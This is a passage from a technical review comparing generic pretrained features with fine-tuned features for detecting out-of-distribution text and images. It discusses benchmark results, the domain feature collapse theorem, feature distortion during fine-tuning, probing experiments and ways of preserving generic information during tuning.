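The pattern also held when Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with nearest neighbours, using the average distance to the ten closest training texts instead of the Mahalanobis distance. On new sources, the FPR95 was 28.7% with generic features and 81.0% with tuned features. On new classes, it was 63.9% with generic features and 32.8% with tuned features.

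They also ran the two detectors from the experiment by Arora and colleagues. Perplexity again had a lower error than the maximum softmax probability on new sources (65.8% against 88.9%) and a higher one on new classes (93.4% against 56.9%). Generic features with the Mahalanobis distance beat perplexity on all four changes of source. On new classes, replacing softmax confidence with the same distance on the tuned features cut the error by 23 points, to 33.9%, without any change to the fine-tuned network.

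Swapping the network affects the generic features far more than the tuned ones:

| Network | Generic, new source | Tuned, new source | Generic, new classes | Tuned, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 60.6% | 85.1% | 75.0% | 33.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 29.9% | 81.0% | 70.7% | 33.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 58.7% | 83.3% | 83.6% | 34.6% |

The direction is the same in all three networks, but the advantage of generic features on new sources is about 51 points for RoBERTa-base and 25 for the other two. The 29.9% often given as the headline figure therefore comes from the most favourable of the three. RoBERTa-large, which is about three times the size of RoBERTa-base, does worse than the smaller network with generic features on both kinds of shift. That result concerns two networks from 2019, and Barkley and colleagues have since reported accurate detection from frozen features across 59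 pairings of newer networks and tasks.

### Pooling

Much of the generic features' weakness on new classes comes from the choice of vector. Chen and colleagues used the marker token's vector in their main experiment so that both networks would get the same treatment. They then tried two averages for the generic features, again with RoBERTa-base and the Mahalanobis distance:

| Vector that represents the text | FPR95, new source | FPR95, new classes |
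|---|---|---|
| Generic, marker token in the last layer | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Generic, average of all tokens in the last layer | 36.1% | 56.4% |
| Generic, average of all tokens in the first and last layers | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| Tuned, marker token in the last layer | 81.0% | 33.9% |

Averaging the generic features over the first and last layers reduces their error on new classes by 23 points, which shrinks the tuned features' lead there from 37 points to 14, but raises their error on new sources by 6 points. Tuned features still do better on new classes and generic features on new sources, but the 70.7% figure depends on the choice of layers as well as on the pretrained network. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the tuned features, since Chen and colleagues did not try the same averaging on them.

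Uppaal and colleagues also compared the marker token with the average of all tokens and found almost no difference. With newsgroup posts as the ID data and texts from different datasets as the OOD data, both versions had AUROCs between 0.986 and 1. These pairs are too easy to show which version is better. To choose a pooling method, developers need a pair that is hard to separate, preferably one made with held-out classes that are not used in the final test.

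### Why "near perfect" is compatible with the trade-off

The paper by Uppaal and colleagues is subtitled *Pre-trained Language Models Are Near Perfect for Out-of-Domain Detection*. They use "out-of-domain" when the ID and OOD texts come from different datasets, which is true of eight of their nine pairs. This definition matters because the subtitle otherwise seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' 70.7%, especially as both groups used RoBERTa-base and the Mahalanobis distance.

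In seven of those eight pairs, the classifier sorts newsgroup posts by topic, and the OOD texts, such as film reviews, image captions and requests to an assistant, come from datasets built for other purposes. The generic features had an FPR95 of 0% on six of these pairs and 1.2% on the seventh. After ordinary fine-tuning, FPR95 ranged from 8.7% to 28.5%. In the eighth pair, with IMDB as the ID data and SST-2 as the OOD data, FPR95 was 0.4% with the generic features and 61.8% with the tuned ones.

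Uppaal and colleagues classify the seven newsgroup pairs as "semantic shift" because the classes differ, although the source, format and length differ too. Chen and colleagues use the term only for new classes from the same source, so the two papers' "semantic shift" results come from different tests.

The ninth pair isolates new classes. Uppaal and colleagues divided the categories of the News Category dataset into two groups, with near-duplicates on the same side. Here the near-perfect detector was close to guessing:

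| Features and score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 93.9% |
| Generic, nearest neighbour | 0.816 | 84.5% |
| Tuned, Mahalanobis | 0.877 | 46.7% |
| Tuned, nearest neighbour | 0.925 | 46.5% |

The paper therefore contains both halves of the trade-off, and its title describes one of them. (Its main table prints identical rows for ordinary and contrastive fine-tuning on this pair, probably by mistake. The epoch-by-epoch results give 47.9% for ordinary fine-tuning with the Mahalanobis distance, which changes nothing.)

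The choice of score matters more for the generic features than for the tuned ones. Switching from Mahalanobis distance to nearest neighbours raises the generic features' AUROC on held-out news classes from 0.550 to 0.816, so the pretrained network does hold information about new classes that the Mahalanobis score mostly misses. On IMDB against SST-2, however, the same switch raises the FPR95 from 0.4% to 21.0%.

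Even when the OOD texts come from a different dataset, whether the generic features detect them near perfectly depends on the ID data. All seven newsgroup pairs share one ID dataset, whose posts average 289 tokens in Chen and colleagues' version, while most of the OOD texts are one or two sentences long. IMDB, which has long reviews, is the exception, and it is also the only one of the seven OOD datasets on which the generic features made measurable errors. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with two ID datasets, using texts from other tasks as OOD. The generic features had an FPR95 of 0.01% when the ID texts were newsgroup posts and 35.8% when they were short film reviews. The tuned features did worse in both cases, at 15.8% and 48.8%.

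Uppaal and colleagues also measured the detector after every epoch of fine-tuning. These figures are for ordinary fine-tuning and the Mahalanobis distance, mostly from single runs:

| Epochs of fine-tuning | FPR95, IMDB against SST-2 | FPR95, held-out news classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (generic) | 0.4% | 93.9% |
| 1 | 25.4% | 62.6% |
| 5 | 47.8% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 61.8% | 47.9% |

The film-review classifier's accuracy rose only from 93.8% after one epoch to 93.9% after ten, while its ability to detect inputs from a new source declined. Features can therefore be more or less tuned, and a result is hard to interpret without the number of epochs. Choosing the version with the highest validation accuracy, as is usual, can mean keeping a late epoch that is a tenth of a point more accurate but worse at detecting new sources.

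### Images from a single domain

For images, the most direct evidence comes from Yang, Yu and Desell (2025). In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, they argue for testing on held-out classes instead of images from other datasets. They choose the held-out classes at random and call the test adjacent OOD detection.

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) extend this to a benchmark of eleven datasets, each limited to one visual domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue, satellite photographs, butterflies, playing cards, diseased leaves or yoga poses. They hold out a third of the classes as OOD and repeat the experiment with five random selections. A second set of OOD images comes from other domains, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays. They chose the X-rays to test the pretrained network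 on images unlike those it had probably seen in pretraining.

That network is DINOv2, which its developers trained without labels on a large, varied collection of images. Yang and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour distances in its features, without fine-tuning, against several detectors on fine-tuned networks, including a fine-tuned DINOv2.

Their error rates seem to be the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images, which Arora and colleagues call FAR95. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on eight of these kinds of images, defines FPR@95 this way. The 2025 paper uses the same evaluation software and also counts rejected ID images as false positives, so its figures should mean the same thing. The table gives averages over ten of the eleven datasets, all with DINOv2.

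| Features and score | False alarms, held-out classes | False alarms, other domains | AUROC, held-out classes | AUROC, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, nearest neighbour | 79.7% | 0.9% | 0.651 | 0.996 |
| Tuned, nearest neighbour | 61.9% | 25.4% | 0.758 | 0.910 |
| Tuned, Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 18.5% | 0.759 | 0.934 |
| Tuned, maximum softmax | 65.4% | 43.0% | 0.751 | 0.820 |

The first two rows are the fair comparison, since only the features differ. With generic features, a detector that catches 95% of the images from other domains also raises false alarms on 9 of every 1,000 familiar images. Catching 95% of the images from held-out classes raises that number to 797. Tuned features reduce it to 619, which is still too many for practical use. The 2026 paper describes detecting held-out classes as largely unsolved.

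The effect of fine-tuning varies a good deal between datasets. On held-out classes of satellite photographs, it cuts the false-alarm rate from 69.1% to 29.8%, and on colon tissue from 67.4% to 31.2%. On pictures of clothing, the rate rises slightly, from 65.6% to 68.5%. Training on labels for some classes evidently does not always help a network recognise other classes as new.

Yang and colleagues excluded the eleventh dataset, photographs of rocks, from the averages as an outlier. Its images range from close-ups of minerals to whole rock formations and a marble countertop. Against inputs from other domains, the generic features had a false alarm rate of 6.6% on this dataset, their highest on any dataset, and the tuned features had 72.1%. As with the Jigsaw comments, a broad range of in-distribution inputs makes out-of-distribution ones harder to detect.

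The paper's abstract reports an FPR@95 of 53% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, for models trained on medical images. In the detailed results, however, 53.0% is the average over all eight sets from other domains, for a ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue and scored with the maximum softmax probability. The rate on MNIST alone is 38.2%, and the other sets range from 3.3% for chest X-rays to 96.1% for textures.

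Comparing that 53.0% with the generic features' 0.0% on the same dataset also exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning, because the network and the score both change. The same ResNet-50 has 13.2% when nearest neighbours replace softmax confidence, and a fine-tuned DINOv2 with nearest neighbours has 1.6%. Most of the apparent failure on colon tissue therefore comes from the score and the choice of network. The averages over ten datasets, 0.9% against 25.4%, are better evidence that fine-tuning does harm.

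AUROC has the same meaning in all these papers, so it allows a comparison between text and images. In each cell, the generic features come first:

| Experiment | Other source or domain | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight text pairs, Mahalanobis, Chen and colleagues | 0.933 and 0.723 | 0.742 and 0.885 |
| IMDB against SST-2, and news classes, Mahalanobis, Uppaal and colleagues | 0.996 and 0.893 | 0.550 and 0.877 |
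| Ten image datasets, nearest neighbour, Yang and colleagues | 0.996 and 0.910 | 0.651 and 0.758 |
| Eight image datasets, Mahalanobis, Yang and colleagues | 0.996 and 0.914 | 0.623 and 0.727 |

The direction is the same in every row. The two image rows come from the same research group and share many datasets, so they count as little more than one result. They still show that the choice between the two distance scores hardly matters for images. Fine-tuning gains about 0.10 on new classes for images, and 0.14 and 0.33 for text.

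The image column for other domains also covers something different from the text column. A house number differs from a slide of colon tissue in both class and source. The benchmark has no pair in which only the source changes, such as slides of the same tissue types from another hospital's scanner. Its 0.9% is good evidence that generic features will catch images meant for another system. Developers worried about slides from another hospital need to collect some and measure that pair themselves.

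## Why the two kinds of features fail on opposite inputs

A distance score can flag an input only if it lies far from the familiar inputs relative to the distances between them. Generic features vary a lot with a text's source and little with its class, and fine-tuning largely reverses this. When a property has little effect on the features, even a large change in it is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between texts.

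### A style axis and a class axis

Suppose that two numbers describe each text. Its style $s$ covers source, length and format, and its class content $c$ covers whatever the label depends on. A network turns them into two features:

$$z_1=a\,s+e_1,\qquad z_2=b\,c+e_2 .$$

Training determines the weights $a$ and $b$. The terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ stand for everything else that affects the features, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5 whatever the weights are.

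Within a class of the training data, let style have a standard deviation of 1 and class content one of 0.3. A text from a new source differs from its class mean by 10 in style and has ordinary content. A text from a new class differs from the nearest class mean by 3 in content and has ordinary style. Dividing each shift by the spread of the familiar texts gives

$$d_{\text{source}}=\frac{10a}{\sqrt{a^2\cdot 1^2+0.5^2}},\qquad d_{\text{class}}=\frac{3b}{\sqrt{b^2\cdot 0.3^2+0.5^2}} .$$

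| Features | Style weight $a$ | Class weight $b$ | New source, in standard deviations | New class, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 1 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 1.2 |
| Tuned | 0.05 | 2 | 1.0 | 7.7 |

If all the variation is Gaussian and unfamiliar texts vary as much as familiar ones, a threshold on the generic features that accepts 95% of familiar texts also accepts 83% of new-class texts, but almost no new-source texts. A threshold set the same way on the tuned features accepts 87% of new-source texts and almost no new-class texts.

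The terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ are essential to this result. Without them, the distance of the new source would be $10a/a=10$ for every weight above zero, because shrinking the style axis shrinks the shift and the spread together. The same holds for any invertible matrix $A$ that rescales or mixes the features. The new difference from the mean is $A(z-\mu)$ and the new covariance is $A\Sigma A^\top$, so the Mahalanobis score becomes

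$$(z-\mu)^\top A^\top\,(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}A\,(z-\mu)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

Shrinking an axis makes the Mahalanobis distance less sensitive to a shift along it only when some other variation along that axis does not shrink too. In a real network, that variation could come from other properties of the text that affect the same feature, or from the small constant $\lambda$ in the covariance. Nearest-neighbour distance does not rescale the axes, so shrinking an axis immediately reduces its influence.

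The weights in the table are invented. Measurements on real networks show whether pretraining and fine-tuning produce anything like them.

### Generic features put all the classes in one cluster

Uppaal and colleagues measured two angles in RoBERTa's features. One is the average angle between the centres of two classes, and the other is the average angle between a text and the centre of its own class. They took both before fine-tuning and after one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning:

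| Training data | Between class centres, before | Text to own centre, before | Between class centres, after | Text to own centre, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, by topic | 1.5° | 4.3° | 91.0° | 19.6° |
| News articles, by category | 3.1° | 9.2° | 88.7° | 33.9° |
| IMDB film reviews, by sentiment | 0.6° | 6.1° | 87.0° | 21.8° |

Small angles alone are weak evidence, because angles depend on where the origin is, and a large component shared by every vector makes them all small. The ratio of the angle between two class centres to the angle between a typical text and its own class centre is more informative. Before fine-tuning, this ratio is about a third for two newsgroup topics, so the topics overlap almost completely, and a tenth for the two sentiments in film reviews. After one epoch, it is 4.6 for the newsgroups and 4.0 for the film reviews.

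Generic features put texts from one source in a single cluster, so a new class from that source falls inside it. Using news articles with some categories held out, Uppaal and colleagues measured the average angle between a text and its nearest class centre. In the generic features, this angle was only 0.14° larger for new categories than for familiar ones, and familiar articles were about 9° from their own class centres. One epoch of fine-tuning raised the difference to 12.2°.

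The effect of $k$ in the nearest-neighbour score is separate evidence that the generic features form a single cluster. Uppaal and colleagues found that, with tuned features, detection stayed strong until $k$ reached the size of a newsgroup class, 400 to 600 posts. Beyond that point, even a familiar post's $k$-th neighbour is in another class and therefore much farther away, so the post begins to resemble an unfamiliar one. Detection with the generic features showed no such drop, as one would expect if they do not form separate class clusters.

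The generic features contain information about classes. Uppaal and colleagues continued RoBERTa's pretraining on the newsgroup posts without labels, then froze the network and trained only a classification head. The head reached about 61% accuracy on twenty topics, compared with 5% for guessing and 86% for training the whole network. A head can use the labels to find the few directions that separate topics. The Mahalanobis distance gives every direction equal weight after rescaling, whether or not it is related to the classes.

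With 768 features, equal weighting makes a shift in only a few directions hard to detect. If the features were Gaussian, the squared distance of a familiar text from its class centre would average 768, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\cdot 768}\approx 39$. A new class that moves a text by 3 standard deviations in one direction adds only 9, far less than the usual difference between the squared distances of two familiar texts. A new source that moves a text by 3 standard deviations in a hundred directions adds 900, which is easy to detect. Sources tend to differ in length, vocabulary, punctuation and formatting together, so they probably shift many directions, while a new topic in the same newspaper may shift only a few.

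Better pretraining can make classes easier to separate, but it cannot make a detector that never uses labels right for every task, because whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the task. Suppose developers hold out all the reviews of Westerns from a set of film reviews. If the classifier sorts reviews by genre, a review of a Western belongs to a new class and the detector should flag it. If the classifier sorts them by sentiment, the same review belongs to a familiar class and the detector should not flag it. A detector built from the same unlabelled reviews gives it the same score in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

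*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* by Yang and colleagues proves a formal result of this kind, the label blindness theorem, which implies that no single detector without labels can work for all unlabelled data. The strict form of the theorem applies when the learned features are completely independent of the labels, and the paper suggests that even a small amount of labelled data could avoid that condition. Pretrained features rarely meet it, since people tend to choose classes that also differ in wording or appearance.

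RoBERTa's geometry may also be partly due to its age. Barkley and colleagues found that the gap between detectors that use local distances and those that use global distances closes as pretrained models get larger.

### Why label training discards the source

Fine-tuning lowers the loss by raising the correct class's logit relative to the others. If positive and negative reviews are equally long and come from the same website, encoding a review's length or source doesn't lower the loss. Yang and colleagues formalize this in *Domain Feature Collapse*, proving that an ideally compressed classifier trained on a single domain, such as chest X-rays or reviews from one website, keeps no information about the domain.

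The theorem needs two definitions. The entropy $H(y)$ measures how uncertain one is about $y$, in bits. It is 1 bit for a label that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(z;y)=H(y)-H(y\mid z).$$

The mutual information between the features $z$ and a balanced two-way label is 1 bit if the features always reveal the label, 0.19 bits if they only allow a guess that is right 75% of the time for either label, and zero if they are independent of the label.

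A representation $z$ of an input $x$ is sufficient for the label $y$ when the input has nothing to add about the label once one knows $z$:

$$I(x;y\mid z)=0 .$$

The whole input is sufficient for its own label, so sufficiency alone does not force a network to discard anything. Yang and colleagues add pressure to compress through the information bottleneck, a loss that penalises everything the representation retains and rewards what it retains about the label:

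$$\mathcal{L}=I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y).$$

The constant $\beta$ balances the terms of the loss. The input consists of domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$. If the two are independent and $x_y$ alone determines the label within the training domain, then by the theorem every sufficient representation $z$ with the lowest loss has $I(x_d;z)=0$, meaning that it contains no information about the domain features.

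A short version of the proof goes as follows:

1. The network computes $z$ from $x$ without randomness, so $H(z\mid x)=0$ and the first term of the loss, $I(x;z)$, equals $H(z)$.
2. Every sufficient representation has the same $I(z;y)$, namely $I(x;y)$. Sufficient representations therefore differ in loss only through $H(z)$, and the best one has the lowest entropy.
3. That entropy cannot be lower than $I(x;y)$, which equals $H(y)$ because the input determines the label. A representation that consists of nothing but the label reaches this minimum.
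4. At the minimum, $H(z)=I(z;y)$, so $H(z\mid y)=0$ and the label determines $z$. The label depends only on $x_y$, which is independent of $x_d$. So $z$ is independent of $x_d$ as well.

For the film-review classifier, the ideal representation is a single bit, positive or negative. Recording the website as well would add entropy without improving any prediction. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur and ignores that he is purple.

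Discarding the domain helps the classifier to label a favourable tweet correctly, but it also hides the tweet from the detector.

### How well the theorem fits real classifiers

The theorem's assumptions are strong. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the classification loss, which has no explicit penalty on $H(z)$, so the theorem applies only if training compresses the features in some other way. Domain and class features are also seldom independent, and training tends to preserve any background property that helps predict the label.

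The proof also concerns only the training data. The theorem places no condition on other inputs, so a network can ignore every difference in style among the training reviews and still respond to the style of a tweet. To conclude that tuned features miss new sources, we must also assume that the network ignores styles absent from the training data.

Taken literally, the theorem would also imply that tuned features miss new classes. Full compression leaves only one code per class. If the network gives a text from a new class one of those codes, the text is at distance zero from a familiar class. Tuned features often do detect new classes, so the compression in real classifiers must be incomplete.

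Detection results can show how incomplete it is. Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which relates the error of a prediction to the mutual information behind it. Suppose half of the test images come from the training domain and half from other domains, and let $d$ record which half an image belongs to. If a detector built on the features $z$ has an error rate of $e$, then

$$I(d;z)\ \ge\ 1-H_b(e),\qquad H_b(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

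Perfect features would supply 1 bit. The table shows the inequality applied to the average DINOv2 results on their image benchmark. The error rate is the average of the detector's miss rate on foreign images, which is 5%, and its false-alarm rate on familiar images.

| Features and score | Error rate | Information about the domain, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, nearest neighbour | 3.0% | 0.81 bits |
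| Tuned, Mahalanobis | 11.8% | 0.48 bits |
| Tuned, nearest neighbour | 15.2% | 0.39 bits |
| Tuned, maximum softmax | 24.0% | 0.20 bits |

The tuned features therefore retain at least 0.48 bits on average, nearly half of the maximum, so the collapse is partial. A poor detection result is weak evidence of collapse. The last three rows of the table use different scores from the same tuned network, so the features contain the same amount of information in all three. The 0.20 bits in the last row mostly reflect how little of that information reaches the softmax probabilities.

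Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure mutual information directly, and that features could contain plenty of domain information and still give poor detection. The inequality gives only a lower bound on that information, so it can prove that the information is present but not that it is absent. Their evidence supports the claim that tuned features make the domain harder to detect, but does not show how much domain information fine-tuning removes.

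*Beyond the Class Subspace*, the follow-up by Yang and colleagues, describes the collapse using directions, which are easier to measure. With $C$ classes, the differences between class means span at most $C-1$ directions. The paper reports that after training on a single domain, essentially all the variation in the features lies in those directions, and the network suppresses all other directions for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In a two-class classifier with 768 features, the features would then vary almost entirely along one direction.

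The paper also tracks the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the features vary appreciably. During fine-tuning on one domain, the effective rank falls and detection errors tend to rise, even when the network starts with rich pretrained features. Suppression alone would not make the Mahalanobis distance fail, since it would shrink the spread of familiar inputs and the shift of unfamiliar ones together. As in the two-axis example, the shift goes undetected only once it is small compared with variation that has not shrunk.

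### Uneven changes during fine-tuning

The collapse theorem compares representations after training and does not cover how training produces them. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analyse the steps of training in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They studied the classifier's accuracy on shifted inputs, not detection, but their analysis describes which features fine-tuning changes.

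They consider a linear network that computes features $Bx$ and a prediction $v^\top Bx$. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs, $Y$ holds the correct outputs and $r=XB^\top v-Y$ is the vector of errors, the gradient of the squared loss with respect to the feature weights is

$$\nabla_B\mathcal{L}=2\,v\,r^\top X .$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu=0$, so $\nabla_B\mathcal{L}\,u=0$ and training never changes the features $Bu$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only in directions the training data cover. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

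An example with two input variables and one feature shows the effect. Suppose the correct output and the pretrained feature are both $x_1+x_2$, but all the training inputs have $x_2=0$. The head starts at $v=0$.

Linear probing, which freezes the feature and trains only the head, brings the head to $v=1$, and the network is correct everywhere. Fine-tuning changes the head and the weight $b_1$ on $x_1$ together. On the training data, only their product matters, so it has to reach 1. With very small training steps, $v^2-b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of −1, which gives $b_1\approx 1.27$ and $v\approx 0.79$. The weight on $x_2$ stays at 1. The network is correct on the training data, since $0.79\times 1.27\approx 1$, but for the input (0, 1) it predicts 0.79 instead of 1.

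With the same numbers, fine-tuning stretches the feature by 27% for familiar inputs but leaves it unchanged for a shift along $x_2$, so the shift becomes 21% smaller relative to the spread of the familiar inputs. This distortion could make the shift harder to detect. Uppaal and colleagues measured a similar stretch in a real network, where the average angle between a newsgroup post and its own class centre grew from 4.3° to 19.6° in one epoch.

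Kumar and colleagues also prove that when the pretrained features are good, the error outside the training directions stays above a fixed level throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not eliminate this error. In their experiments on ten shifted image datasets, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy and linear probing 66.2%, although fine-tuning was about two points better on familiar data. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

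The effect depends on the theory's conditions. Fine-tuning was better by almost ten points on CIFAR-10.1, a near-copy of the CIFAR-10 training source. It was also better on shifted animal photographs when the researchers used a weaker pretrained network.

In measurements on Living-17, a dataset of animal photographs whose shifted images show other subtypes of the same classes, such as polar bears where the training images show black bears, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the features of unfamiliar inputs hardly move. The features of shifted images did move less, but only 11% less, so the theory describes only a small part of what happened in this network.

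Distortion and collapse also imply different outcomes for a new source. In the linear theory, a style that never occurs in training keeps its pretrained features, so much of its shift should survive. Under collapse, the network learns to ignore style. Real training data lie between the two cases. The reviews on one website vary in length, so fine-tuning can change how the network represents length, but they may contain no hashtags. Even so, a change that fits the training reviews can alter the features of a hashtag, because deep networks use the same weights for many properties.

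### Testing which information disappears

Chen and colleagues used probes to look for the loss directly. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a network's features while the network stays fixed. If the probe predicts the property accurately on new examples, the features contain information about that property in a readable form.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on the short film reviews of SST-2 and saved the network at stages during training. They used one probe to predict the length of a sentence and another to predict whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words. Neither property indicates whether a review is positive. Each probe had 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for choosing its settings and 10,000 for the final test. At each saved stage, the researchers also measured how well the Mahalanobis distance detected the much longer IMDB reviews.

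As fine-tuning went on, accuracy on SST-2 tended to rise. Both probes became less accurate, and detection of the IMDB reviews also declined. Chen and colleagues report similar trends on their other dataset pairs in which the text comes from a new source.

The two-axis example predicts this pattern. With a style weight of 1, style accounts for $1/1.25$, or 80%, of the variation in the first feature, so a probe can read it well. With a weight of 0.05, style accounts for only 1% of the variation, which is too little for either the probe or the distance score to work well.

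The experiment is correlational, however. Anything that changes steadily during fine-tuning will correlate with detection, whether or not it affects detection. The loss of length information is a plausible reason the detector misses IMDB reviews, but the loss of word-order information is not, because reviews in both datasets normally have their words in the right order. The decline of the word-order probe probably shows that fine-tuning disturbs general linguistic information. Chen and colleagues also tried training methods meant to preserve the pretrained features, and these recovered part of the lost detection, which makes a causal link more likely.

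Developers can run the same kind of probe on their own classifier, using a property that separates the expected sources and that the label does not depend on, such as length, the presence of hashtags or the type of punctuation. Each value of the property should appear equally often within each class of the probing texts. Otherwise the probe can score well by using information about the class, which fine-tuning makes easier to extract.

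Researchers then save the network before fine-tuning and after every epoch, and compute the features of the same texts at each stage. A logistic regression is usually enough for the probe, with its regularisation chosen on a validation set. The probe should get the same training texts and range of settings at every stage, so that a fall in accuracy reflects a change in the features. Training the probe on randomly shuffled property labels gives a baseline whose accuracy should stay at chance.

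To diagnose failures, developers can train a probe to predict a text's source, using labelled examples from the familiar source and one new source. They then compare its AUROC on held-out texts with that of the distance score. If the probe separates the sources well and the distance score does not, the tuned features still contain the information needed to tell the sources apart, and a different score may recover it. If both fail, that information is missing or too faint for a simple probe to detect, and the generic features are a better place to look for it. The probe cannot replace the detector, because it is trained on examples of the source that the detector is supposed to recognise as new.

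To test whether a property causes the detector's advantage or only correlates with it, developers can change the property and measure detection again. For example, they can cut the long reviews to the length of the short ones and rescore them with the generic features. If most of the advantage disappears, length was responsible for it. If the detector still flags the shortened reviews, it must be using other differences between the sources, and developers can repeat the test with punctuation or vocabulary.

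## Keeping generic information inside one tuned model

Running a generic and a tuned network side by side roughly doubles the computation needed for each prediction. Developers can avoid this if the tuned network keeps enough generic information to recognise a new source. Running the input through that network once then gives both the label and the features for the novelty score.

Ordinary fine-tuning makes that information harder to detect, so developers have to change the training. The simplest change is to stop it sooner.

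### Stopping early

Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify newsgroup posts and tested it on sentences from RTE, using the Mahalanobis distance. When they first continued RoBERTa's pretraining on the unlabelled posts for three epochs, AUROC fell from 0.955 after one epoch of fine-tuning to 0.919 after ten. Without the extra pretraining, it fell less, from 0.961 to 0.945.

Stopping after one epoch can also leave a classifier less accurate. Between the first epoch and the tenth, accuracy rose from 80.7% to 86.1% in the run with extra pretraining, and from 74.5% to 89.0% for the news-article classifier with ordinary fine-tuning. Only the film-review classifier barely improved after the first epoch.

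A reasonable rule is to keep the earliest epoch whose accuracy is within one point of the best. Applied to the results for ordinary fine-tuning, mostly from single runs, it gives this:

| ID and OOD data | Epoch kept | Accuracy there (best) | FPR95 there | FPR95 after ten epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB against SST-2 | 1 | 93.8% (94.1%) | 25.4% | 61.8% |
| Newsgroup posts against RTE | 4 | 85.1% (85.9%) | 23.8% | 28.5% |
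| News, held-out classes | 7 | 88.4% (89.0%) | 47.5% | 47.9% |

The rule does no harm on any of the three pairs, but it helps a lot only where the labels are easy to learn.

Whether a short training run is enough to detect new classes depends on the detection score. On held-out news classes, detection with the Mahalanobis distance kept improving well after the first epoch. With nearest neighbours, FPR95 was 48.1% after one epoch, 44.6% after three and 48.9% after ten, so a developer who uses that score has little reason to train for longer except to improve accuracy.

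### Training only the head

Training only the classification head leaves the pretrained features unchanged, so a distance score keeps the strengths and weaknesses of generic features.

Training only the head gives lower accuracy than full tuning. On the newsgroup posts, the difference was about 25 points, even with ten times as many epochs for the head. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made the same comparison on images, using a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. With all the training data, head-only training was 6 points less accurate on ImageNet-1K, 9 on photographs of food and 23 on CIFAR-100.

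With only two labelled images per class, the order reversed on all three datasets. On the food photographs, for example, training only the head reached 47.9%, compared with 27.1% for full tuning. Head-only training is therefore sensible when labels are scarce, or when a quick test shows that the pretrained features already separate the classes.

### Regularised tuning

Developers can limit how much a network's features change during tuning, instead of freezing the network or tuning it freely. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with RoBERTa-base on their eight text pairs, using the Mahalanobis distance.

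RecAdam is an optimiser, the algorithm that updates a network's weights, and it pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values $\theta$. At training step $t$ it in effect minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_t=\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+(1-\lambda_t)\,\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert\theta_t-\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull, which fades during training as $\lambda_t$ rises from near 0 to near 1. This fading may be why RecAdam made little difference. FPR95 fell from 81.0% to 78.4% on new sources and from 33.9% to 33.1% on new classes.

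The next method gives the head a learning rate ten times that of the rest of the network. The head then fits the labels sooner, so the errors that drive changes in the features are smaller. The method lowered FPR95 to 76.2% on new sources and 31.6% on new classes. Both gains are small, but they require changing only one setting.

Linear probing before fine-tuning preserves more of the generic information. Developers first train the head on the frozen network, then train everything together. According to Kumar and colleagues' analysis, if the head of a linear network can fit the labels perfectly, probing removes the errors that would otherwise change the features, so later fine-tuning changes nothing. RoBERTa's head cannot fit most tasks that well, so fine-tuning still changes its features, but it starts from a better head.

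This method cut FPR95 on new sources to 60.3% but raised it on new classes to 41.6%. Its average over the two shifts is 50.9%, almost the same as the 50.3% of the unmodified generic features. Its advantages are that the classifier's own network does the detection and that errors are spread more evenly over the two shifts.

### Margin-based contrastive training

Instead of limiting how far the features move, Zhou and colleagues add a loss that controls the distances between training texts. For each text $i$ in a batch, let $P(i)$ be the other texts with the same label and $N(i)$ the texts with different labels. The loss has two parts:

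$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}=\sum_i\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\lVert z_i-z_p\rVert^2,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}=\sum_i\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n\in N(i)}\max\big(0,\ \xi-\lVert z_i-z_n\rVert^2\big).$$

The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between any two texts in the batch that share a label. If it is 9, a positive and a negative review at a squared distance of 4 add 5 to the inner sum of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}$, and such a pair at 10 adds nothing. Training therefore draws texts of the same class together and pushes texts of different classes apart until they are farther from each other than the most distant pair within any class. Zhou and colleagues divide the sum of the two parts by the number of texts and the number of features, then add the result to the usual classification loss with a weight of 2.

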